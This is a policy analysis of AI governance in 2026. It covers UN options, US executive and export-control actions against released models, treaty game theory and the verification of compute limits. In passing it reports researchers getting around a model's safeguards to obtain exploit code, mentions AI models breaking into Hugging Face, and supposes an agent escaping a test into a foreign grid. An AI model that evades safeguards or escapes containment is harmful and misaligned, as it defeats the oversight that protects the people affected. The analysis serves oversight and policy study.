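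Mottley defended the emphasis on investment as relevant to safety, arguing that a country that can't understand or regulate AI can't protect its own people. Her argument is reasonable for a country like Maravia, where nobody may be able to tell whether a model is behaving dangerously in a hospital. But extra chips would not stop an unsafe training run in California.

In September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway adopted a declaration calling for frontier models to be kept under human control (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). Lulu Ranne, Finland's transport and communications minister, said the Bridgetown summit had heeded the declaration (Telecompaper, *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*). Neither the declaration nor the summit created an authority, but governments could start work on one when the Global Dialogue meets in New York in May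 2027, about halfway to Guterres's deadline.

### Vetoes and enforcement

The UN has three main ways to create rules or institutions for AI.

| Route | Who must agree | Whom it binds | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security Council decision | Nine of 15 members, with no veto from the US, China, Russia, Britain or France | Every UN member | Resolution 1540 of 2004, which made states outlaw terrorists' access to weapons of mass destruction |
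| General Assembly resolution | A majority of those voting, or two thirds on important questions | No state, outside the UN's own affairs | The AI panel and the Global Dialogue |
| New treaty | Each state that joins | The states that join | The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer |

None of these can bind the US or China without that country's consent. A Security Council decision would be the strongest in theory, but it would work mainly against countries without a veto. The Council could impose sanctions if Maravia hosted a reckless developer, but the US could block them if the developer were American. An authority that was strict only with weak countries would lose much of the legitimacy that was supposed to justify it.

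The Montreal Protocol offers a partial answer. Its members restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, which gave those countries a reason to join. From 1990 a fund helped poorer members pay for the transition, much as Bridgetown's participants want help with AI. A two-thirds majority can also tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers without waiting for every parliament to ratify the change. Every UN member eventually joined. An AI treaty could similarly include a fund for capacity-building and a rule that members buy only from developers that meet the standard. A large enough group of countries could start this without American consent.

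The ozone case was easier because the US supported the agreement and the main manufacturers expected to sell substitutes. No AI developer has a substitute that would earn as much as frontier models. Members would also have to give up American models that failed the test, which would be expensive for Maravia's hospitals, and Washington might retaliate.

Another possible reply is that a UN body could do useful work without the power to punish anyone. Countries could agree on what counts as an incident, warn each other quickly and compare test results. This is the most practical part of what Bengio and Guterres want, and even some governments that oppose a world regulator might accept it. The US and China have already agreed with each other on a narrow arrangement for AI incidents. But the reports would come largely from companies and governments that might prefer to hide an embarrassing failure,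 so a voluntary system would probably miss some of the worst cases.

### Speed

The Security Council's permanent members still reflect the world of 1945, and many UN procedures date from "an era of telegrams", according to an analysis from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. More recently, the UN took almost 22 months to get from its advisory body's report to the first session of the Global Dialogue, and it spent all that time setting up two bodies that can't order anyone to do anything. The UN panel estimates that AI agents' capacity for software tasks doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would have grown by a factor of 9 to 45 over those 22 months.

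A body with real powers would normally take longer to set up, because governments have more to lose from it. But Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence, argues that every country should immediately license AI companies, both before they develop a system and before they release it, and exclude any that can't meet basic safety requirements.

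The UN can move faster when its large members want it to. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, a little over two years after scientists reported the ozone hole, and it took effect in January 1989. That is still slow compared with the pace of AI development, but national regulators could adopt common tests during the negotiations, and the treaty could later make those tests compulsory.

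### Control by repressive governments

Democracies would share a UN authority with governments that censor their citizens and use AI to watch them. Such governments might define a "safe" model as one that refuses to criticise officials, or use incident reports to learn about weaknesses in other countries' systems. Amodei's coalition would exclude repressive states partly for reasons like these.

The UN's convention on cybercrime shows how this can happen. Russia started the process in 2019 over Western opposition, and the General Assembly adopted the text in December 2024. Western governments secured some safeguards, but human-rights groups warned that the convention could still help governments obtain data on critics and journalists abroad. The process also took five years, which counts against a UN authority on speed.

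A narrow mandate would reduce the danger. If the authority could test only for catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and loss of control, it would have no power to judge what a model says about politics. Repressive governments also have reason to fear those risks. Amodei's proposal to the Security Council, to begin with agreements that all countries can support, would fit a UN body better than his own coalition of democracies.

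Members might still try to widen the mandate later. A treaty would then be safer than a powerful agency under the Security Council, because a democracy such as the United States could refuse to ratify an amendment or withdraw. China and Russia could do the same.

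## The case against any new agency

Some people don't want any new body for AI, national or international. They want existing agencies to apply existing laws to it, though most don't claim that AI is harmless. They expect a new regulator to slow useful work, protect large companies from small ones, and hold back democracies more than their rivals. The White House adopted much of this position in March 2026. Three months later, it used an export law to force a company to withdraw two frontier models.

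### Regulators that know their sectors

The main objection in the Center for Data Innovation's *There Is No Master Regulator for All Human Decision Making* (2023) is that it takes different specialists to notice the different harms AI can do, such as misreading a scan or refusing loans to good borrowers. The paper adds that the United States never had a federal internet agency. Online companies didn't need a licence from one, and existing regulators adapted to the new risks. After Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, an opinion piece in The Hill proposed "making every agency an AI agency", so that railway regulators, for example, would deal with AI on the railways.

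The Federalist Society's *The Problem with AI Licensing* concedes that gathering technical experts in one place might help. But it argues that deciding whether a particular use of AI is acceptable takes policy expertise, which dozens of agencies already have. It warns that an agency with power over every use of AI would end up regulating the whole economy, as a "shadow legislator" in place of Congress.

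In 2024 the US Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, which gave companies a better chance of defeating new rules. A Council on Foreign Relations commentary that year concluded that using existing powers might have become more practical, since agencies wouldn't spend scarce resources on new procedures that could be challenged in court.

These are good arguments against an agency for all AI, but most current proposals are for something narrower. The agency Anthropic proposes, for instance, would deal with only four catastrophic risks. If a hospital uses Heron, the imaginary model from the earlier sections, to read scans, the Food and Drug Administration can regulate that use, and if a bank uses Heron to approve loans, banking regulators can do the same. But if Heron helps a biology graduate make a pathogen, no sector regulator is responsible.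 The police can arrest the graduate, but no federal agency has clear authority to make Northlight test Heron beforehand.

### Small firms and foreign rivals

The cost of complying with a regulator doesn't shrink in proportion to a company's size. Suppose a licence costs $20 million in staff time, testing and legal fees. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion, and 20 percent for one that earns $100 million. A revenue threshold like Anthropic's would exempt the smaller company until it grew, but its investors might still worry about the later cost.

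Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, worries about concentrated power as well as cost. OpenAI and Anthropic had backed a petition in which 1,224 AI workers called for regulation to "pace the frontier" and allow time to deal with new risks. Semafor reports that Zuckerberg disagreed in the Wall Street Journal, arguing that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions". If only approved developers may build the most capable models, those developers and the officials who approve them gain a great deal of power over everyone else.

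But frontier models are so expensive to train that only a few companies, including Meta, can now afford to try. Zuckerberg's argument is most persuasive against a permanent ban or a licensing requirement for training. It is much weaker against a test before release, because a model that passes can still be released to everyone.

Abroad, the same dislike of central control led the White House science adviser to reject "global governance" at the Security Council. President Trump describes AI as a race with China in which there is no "second place" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A democracy that signed a limit on AI would probably have to respect it, because its courts, journalists and whistleblowers could expose a breach, while a government that controls all of these could sign and carry on in secret. This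 objection is weaker if outsiders could detect cheating.

### The framework and the executive order

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) advises Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". It favours existing regulators, industry-led standards, and "regulatory sandboxes", where companies can try out products under relaxed rules. Congress would also stop states from regulating AI development, on the ground that development crosses state lines and affects national security. States could not penalise a developer for someone else's unlawful use of its model, but they would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children.

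These recommendations leave a gap in the oversight of AI development. Existing federal regulators would handle AI applications in their own sectors, but the states would lose their say over development and no new federal body would oversee it. The framework comes closest to filling the gap where it recommends that Congress ensure national-security agencies can understand frontier models and plan for the dangers, but it does not propose any new power over developers.

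Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency, the electronic intelligence service, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of what a model can do in cyber operations. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The order doesn't provide for tests of biological risk or loss of control.

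BGR Group, a lobbying firm, reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that a draft the administration rejected in May would have allowed 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14. CAISI didn't get the central role, and the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* cites reports that officials wanted to keep this work with the traditional security agencies.

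The order's section on frontier models ends with a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer applies only to that section, so it does not promise that developers will never need permission. Elsewhere, the order preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws, and it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A developer therefore could not use the disclaimer to stop officials if they found a power to block models elsewhere in federal law, as they did ten days later.

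### The September accord

The administration's other substitute for an agency is self-policing. On 29 September, at the White House, Trump signed an accord with Amodei, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. The companies promised to put "robust internal controls" on their AI, have an independent external auditor check whether the controls work, and set up a board committee at each company to review the auditors' reports. They also promised to try to stop their tools from breaking into other systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

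Trump called the accord "morally binding", which presumably means that no court will enforce it. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that he expected the companies to police each other because "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong. A company has a strong reason to avoid a scandal, but it can't lose more than everything it owns, and a catastrophe could cause other people far greater losses. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had committed to it before. The accord's text does allow the steps to be turned into law later.

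Progress on the companies' promises has been slow. On 6 December, about ten weeks after the signing, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the signatories would hire their external auditors by 31 December and had set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Each company will hire its own auditor, so it could look for a lenient one.

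Trump had also spoken of a group of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that he announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. It is unclear whether this is the promised group. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force with three other officials, and Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the Force is to consult consumers, religious organisations and public-interest groups as well as AI companies.

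The Force began work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline, which would fall in the first half of February 2027. It told developers to report incidents and warned that a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But the Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it can't fine a company that hides an incident. It would have to ask an agency with legal powers to act, and the companies had already seen such powers used in June.

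### Two models withdrawn

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations, which used it to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

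On 12 June, three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence for something that did not previously require one. The Commerce Department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

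Anthropic now needed a licence before it gave any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. The rule covered the company's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report. Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

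The administration and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" and its unwillingness to deal with the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration code. The tested models included Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that American export controls could not keep from foreigners. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if the result is right, withdrawing Fable gave very little protection against the flaw Amazon found.

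On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day, 19 days after the letter. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

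OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but on 26 June, the day Mythos partly returned, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had asked for this, and Altman called it "bad news", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. This time, a request was enough to delay the wide launch until the administration cleared it on 8 July, and the public got GPT-5.6 the next day. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not say what they were, according to Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*.

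### Licensing without a statute

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. No law set up that system, and the think tank considers the framework "voluntary" in name only, because any developer that refuses a request knows what happened to Anthropic. Lutnick's wording supports the critics. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

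For Anthropic, this was plainly licensing between 12 and 30 June, at least for foreign users. OpenAI's case was less formal because the company agreed to a request. Neither case gave other developers a rule to follow. Applicants for an ordinary licence can usually read what they have to prove, so in this respect the June system was worse for developers than the licensing the administration had ruled out.

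S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export bureau, defended the letter at a House hearing in July. He said it did not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review export licence applications. After a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, he denied that a phone call had prompted the letter. He said the government had assessed the risk itself, and that CAISI was the part of the department that did such assessments. He expected more rules on releases and named the June order as the framework for now.

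This is a reasonable defence of the government's having the power. If a company releases a model that can help attackers break into hospitals or banks, the government shouldn't have to wait for Congress before acting. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

Kessler's answers were less convincing on whether the system is voluntary. When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 before finishing the framework that developers were supposed to join voluntarily. The order gave officials until the start of August to design the framework.

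Criticism came from both parties. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", which fits the administration's general view.

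### Secret standards and no clear appeal

People who prefer existing agencies can cite a real example of a fast response. The Commerce Department acted three days after Fable's release, faster than most of the proposed agencies could have. Under Anthropic's framework, an agency limited to listed violations would probably have had to wait for the independent evaluator's review, and a court order might have taken even longer.

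Nobody outside the government and the companies can check whether the decision was right, though, because the department published neither its reasons nor a standard for when a flaw is serious enough to block a model. Anthropic writes that CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI already thought so on 12 June, it is hard to see what the letter was based on. CAISI may have reached that view later, or the government may have had other evidence. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since started drafting a common scale for the severity of such flaws, which would help, but the government would still have to say which scores justify a ban.

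Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to rule out. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times. Neither fact shows that politics affected the decisions, and Amazon's finding was a reason to look at Fable in particular. But without a public standard, neither company can prove whether OpenAI was favoured or Anthropic was singled out.

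The fear that a regulator would favour large firms also applies to private negotiation, perhaps more strongly, because a published rule at least gives every company the same information. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Bessent, but few start-ups could expect two cabinet secretaries to negotiate with them.

Anthropic had no obvious place to appeal. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the law that companies normally use to challenge a federal agency in court, although constitutional claims remain possible. A company can appeal some decisions inside the Commerce Department, but those appeals go to the under secretary who runs the export bureau, Kessler, whose boss had sent the letter. In its March framework, the White House had asked Congress to give Americans a way to seek redress when an agency censors speech on an AI platform, but it did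 not ask for one for developers whose entire model becomes unavailable.

A new statute would not automatically fix this. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order could last 45 days before a court could hear most objections to it. That is more than twice as long as Fable was unavailable. But to issue the order, the secretary would need to find an imminent catastrophic risk, as the bill defines it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would have fallen well short of that standard.

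Export law is also poorly suited to the danger. It controls what foreigners can get, so an American criminal could legally have used Fable throughout June if Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality. It would also have done little about the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July, because the break-in didn't require anyone to export them. At most, the department could have restricted OpenAI's foreign employees.

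Opponents of a new agency can fairly answer that the June events were a failure of unchecked government power, and that an agency would give officials more of it. Congress could narrow the export power without creating an agency. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* proposes that Congress change how export controls apply to AI, so that they don't operate as a "black box" beside the new law. The Center for American Progress would allow temporary restrictions on a model but require disclosure and access to the courts, and perhaps let Congress override the restrictions. The Commerce Department could follow all these rules without a new agency, but only Congress can make them binding.

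## Whether national rules suffice, and whether an international agreement could be verified

Congress can pass laws that bind Anthropic and OpenAI, but it has no authority over a developer in Hangzhou whose models Americans can download. Whether a national regulator would be enough depends on how far ahead American developers are and how much of the danger comes from the leading models.

### What one country can do alone

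The US has strong control over AI hardware. It has most of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, and very few companies can make the parts needed to build more. These companies include ASML and Taiwan's main chipmaker, TSMC. *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how to enforce AI treaties, counts only three firms that make the high-speed memory (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Most of these companies are foreign, but they depend on American technology, so the US can restrict their sales too.

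In November 2026 the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy was the second-tier H200, and only under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That month the Commerce Department tightened the rules on overseas data centres, where Chinese customers had been able to rent chips they couldn't import. But Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said China was ordering few H200s because it wanted to build its own chips. He thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. If he is wrong, the US will lose much of the leverage its export controls provide.

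In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought domestic regulation might be enough for a while, if export controls held and developers protected their model weights from theft. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt to superintelligence. A year later, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that the nearest Chinese company might catch up only about six months into an American pause. The two views are compatible, because a six-month lead is long enough for a rule that delays each release by a few weeks of testing, but not for a pause of several years.

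How much a national rule helps also depends on the danger. Suppose American and Chinese developers each have a 10 percent chance of disastrously losing control of a model in a given year, and the two chances are independent. The chance of at least one disaster that year is 19 percent. If American rules removed the American risk, the chance would fall to 10 percent, even without a treaty.

Misuse is different, because a terrorist needs only one model that is good enough. If a foreign open model can help someone make a pathogen, strict safeguards on American models won't prevent much. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that one side's restraint can then put it at a disadvantage while doing little about the risk.

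Fear of that disadvantage has already affected both governments. Baker and colleagues write that American lobbyists appear to have turned Congress against regulation by arguing that strict rules would give China the lead. They think China's government also backed away from stricter proposals, during a debate in which some people called failing to develop AI the greatest threat to security.

### When restraint depends on the other side

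A simple model shows when one country's restraint depends on the other's. Two countries each choose whether to race or slow down. If only one races, it gains 2 from its lead and the other loses 6, on the assumption that falling behind hurts more than getting ahead helps. Each country that races also creates a risk of disaster, which lowers each country's expected payoff by *r*. If both race, neither gets a lead and each expects to lose 2*r*. The table gives one country's payoffs, and the other faces the same choice.

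| Expected damage per racing country (*r*) | Both slow | It races, the other slows | It slows, the other races | Both race | Its best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −7 | −2 | Race regardless |
| 4 | 0 | −2 | −10 | −8 | Slow only if the other does |
| 8 | 0 | −6 | −14 | −16 | Slow regardless |

When *r* is 1, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and end up at −2, although both would get 0 if both slowed down. When *r* is 4, a country prefers to slow down if its rival slows down and to race if its rival races. When *r* is 8, racing is so dangerous that a country should slow down even if its rival races. With these numbers, the countries' behaviour changes at *r* = 2 and *r* = 6.

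A government that puts *r* above 6 doesn't need a treaty before it regulates at home. One that puts it below 2 would want to cheat on a treaty, so the treaty would have to come with penalties. In between, each country mainly needs to know what the other is doing. If *q* is the chance that the other country is secretly racing, slowing down is the better choice when

*q* < (*r* − 2)/4

For *r* = 4 the limit is 50 percent, and for *r* = 2.5 it is 12.5 percent. So inspections don't have to be perfect, and the more dangerous a government thinks the race is, the more doubt it can tolerate about its rival. Some apparent disputes about verification are therefore really about how dangerous AI is. President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation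 and competition* (2026), which would be consistent with a fairly low estimate of *r*.

The model leaves out that countries make this choice repeatedly. If inspectors caught one country cheating within a few weeks, the other could start racing again, and the country that cheated would gain only a short lead. Fast detection can therefore support an agreement even between governments that would each like to break it.

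### What the IAEA's record supports

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency to the UN General Assembly in December 1953. He wanted it to work largely as a bank, to which governments would hand over uranium and other nuclear material for peaceful use. The IAEA opened in 1957 but never did much of this. Its main work at first was promoting civilian nuclear technology, and its early inspections covered only the reactors and materials that governments had agreed to let it check.

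The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, widened inspections by requiring members without nuclear weapons to let the IAEA check all their nuclear material. Inspectors compared each country's accounts with their own measurements, and used seals and cameras to check that nothing had moved between visits. The five recognised nuclear powers had no such duty, though they later opened some civilian sites voluntarily.

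Iraq belonged to the treaty and passed its inspections throughout the 1980s. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much stronger powers from the Security Council found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, a site that IAEA staff had visited regularly. They had missed it because they checked only the material that Iraq declared.

In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, a set of stronger rules that countries can choose to accept. It gives inspectors information about related activities, such as uranium mining and centrifuge manufacturing. Inspectors can also visit more buildings at short notice and take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared work. About 140 countries have accepted the protocol.

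This record suggests that governments will let foreign inspectors into sensitive sites, and that inspectors can keep reliable accounts of what a country declares. But it took 40 years and a serious failure for inspectors to get the power to look for what a country hides. Detecting a violation also doesn't guarantee that it will be corrected. In 1992 the agency's samples suggested that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea refused further access, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

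The treaty promised countries help with civilian nuclear power if they gave up nuclear weapons, and a similar bargain might also work for AI. Baker and colleagues suggest that the US could relax some of its sweeping export bans if inspectors could check how a buyer uses its chips. China would then get something in return for letting inspectors in.

The nuclear analogy fails because AI inspectors would have to measure different things. The IAEA plans its inspections around quantities such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly what a first bomb might need, and that amount doesn't shrink every year. An AI chip looks the same whether it is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model, so AI inspectors would have to measure computation and examine software. They would also have to account for models that a thief can copy onto a drive.

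The IAEA carries out most of its inspections in countries without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agreement would have to cover the two leading AI countries. A better precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites.

### Hiding a training run

The H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, can do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in a long training run. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes

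10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

The table illustrates this, using Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about 10 megawatts (MW) for 10,000 H100s and Scher and colleagues' 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s.

| Training run | Chips for 100 days | Power | Cost of the chips | Chips if the run takes a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 29 MW | $900 million | 7,900 |
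| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 3 MW | $90 million | 790 |

The larger run would be hard to hide from satellites. At 10 MW or more, a data centre needs cooling towers or big water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on a building that may cover only 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program searching satellite images recognised every data centre in the sample above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which drew 3.2 MW. That is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a 3 MW site uses the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, so the 10^25 run could probably go unnoticed.

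A violator could also make the larger training run harder to detect by spreading it over a year, which would require only 7,900 chips and about 8 MW. Alternatively, the violator could divide 29,000 chips among ten ordinary-looking buildings and train across all of them. This is slower and technically harder, but it gets easier as methods improve. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres for this reason.

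A government could go further and disguise a secret data centre as a cryptocurrency mine. The US alone has 137 known mines, some drawing hundreds of megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think sites at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

Hiding the chips under the sea is less promising. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, find that power and cooling would be manageable for 100,000 chips but that repairs would be a severe problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Teague and colleagues think a disguised or underground site on land is more likely. Such a site would still need technicians, and any of them might reveal it.

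Sales records are of limited help in tracking chips. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. The 10^26 run would need only 3 percent of those untraced chips.

Better algorithms make all of this harder. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months, roughly the pace researchers have estimated for language models up to 2023. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in a little over two years, and 10^24 about two years after that. The 10^24 run would need 290 chips for 100 days, and those chips would fit in three shipping containers. If a treaty kept its threshold at 10^26, inspectors could still count the large runs correctly, but developers could get the ability the treaty was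 meant to prevent with runs below the threshold.

Lawmakers can lower the threshold as algorithms improve, but then inspectors have to find smaller sites. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would start a ban at levels ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24, partly to allow for algorithmic progress. They would also monitor runs above 10^22 and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. A rule that strict would affect many universities and ordinary companies.

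Scher and colleagues would also restrict some research on algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that if a treaty controls only computation, progress will continue through better data and algorithms. It also lists research on decentralised training as a possible target, because such training would make cheating easier. Inspectors would rely largely on interviews and whistleblowers. The research limits are probably the hardest part of the proposal to accept, because a few people can work out a better algorithm without buying anything an inspector could count, and a government that polices research ideas could easily misuse the power. Supporters can answer that without such limits, a threshold on computation may work for only a few years.

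### Checking the chips that inspectors know about

Finding hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail as thresholds fall. Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking new chips from the factory and monitoring chips at known sites will stay feasible for longer. If inspectors tracked every new chip, they would need to search only for chips sold before tracking began. Those chips would gradually wear out, although better algorithms would make the ones still working more useful.

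At a known site, inspectors could use a method called compute accounting. The operator declares what its chips did, and the inspectors rerun parts of a sample of that work to check it, then add up the unexplained chip-days. A data centre with 50,000 chips has 5 million chip-days available in 100 days. Inspectors must account for at least 42 percent of that time to rule out a secret training run of 10^26 operations, and at least 94 percent to rule out one of 10^25. If a country had ten such sites and could train across them, ruling out a 10^25 run would require accounting for more than 99 percent of the time at each.

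Baker and colleagues describe six ways to collect the evidence. Chips could have built-in security features that record what they do. Inspectors could attach devices that read the data passing between chips, or sensors that measure things like power use. The other three methods rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and each country's own spies. Baker and colleagues think each method could eventually provide meaningful evidence by itself, so anyone cheating would have to defeat all six.

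The methods that rely on people could start soon, but they work only if someone discloses what they know or lies unconvincingly. The technical methods are less ready. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the methods they examined needed years of research, though physical access could often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras right away. They could also limit the connections between small groups of chips, so that each group could be used to answer users' questions but couldn't exchange enough data to join a large training run. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten still considered parts of both tracking and monitoring unsolved.

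Trust in the equipment is another problem. China might suspect that an American chip's security features were a way to spy on it, and the US would have similar doubts about a Chinese sensor. Rerunning part of a company's training also means handling its code and data. The two countries would therefore need a small data centre that both considered secure.

Even perfect accounting wouldn't show that a model was safe. An agreement might instead require each side to test its models for dangerous abilities, and inspectors would then have to confirm that the model tested was the one in use. Scher and Thiergart think special hardware can help with that, but it can't make up for weak tests, so a country could comply with every rule and still release a dangerous model.

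### The US–China arrangement on AI incidents

The commitments the US and China made in 2026 require no inspections. During President Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. They also planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) is almost the same as China's text on the dialogue and the channel, but uses "super intelligence" where China's uses "AI". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

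Bessent said in November that each side would be able to alert the other directly to a serious incident. He also expected them to share good practices for testing models before release. China's public summary did not mention sharing these practices, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither government had said who would staff the alert channel, which incidents would warrant an alert, or what should happen after one.

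If an American AI agent escaped from a test and got into a Chinese power company's network, officials in Beijing might reasonably think the US had attacked them. Christopher LaRoche warns of this kind of misreading in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes. A quick message from Washington could help, but only if the Chinese officials believed it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this will work. The agreement would be very hard to verify, because an outsider who sees a missile launch can't tell whether a person or a program approved it.

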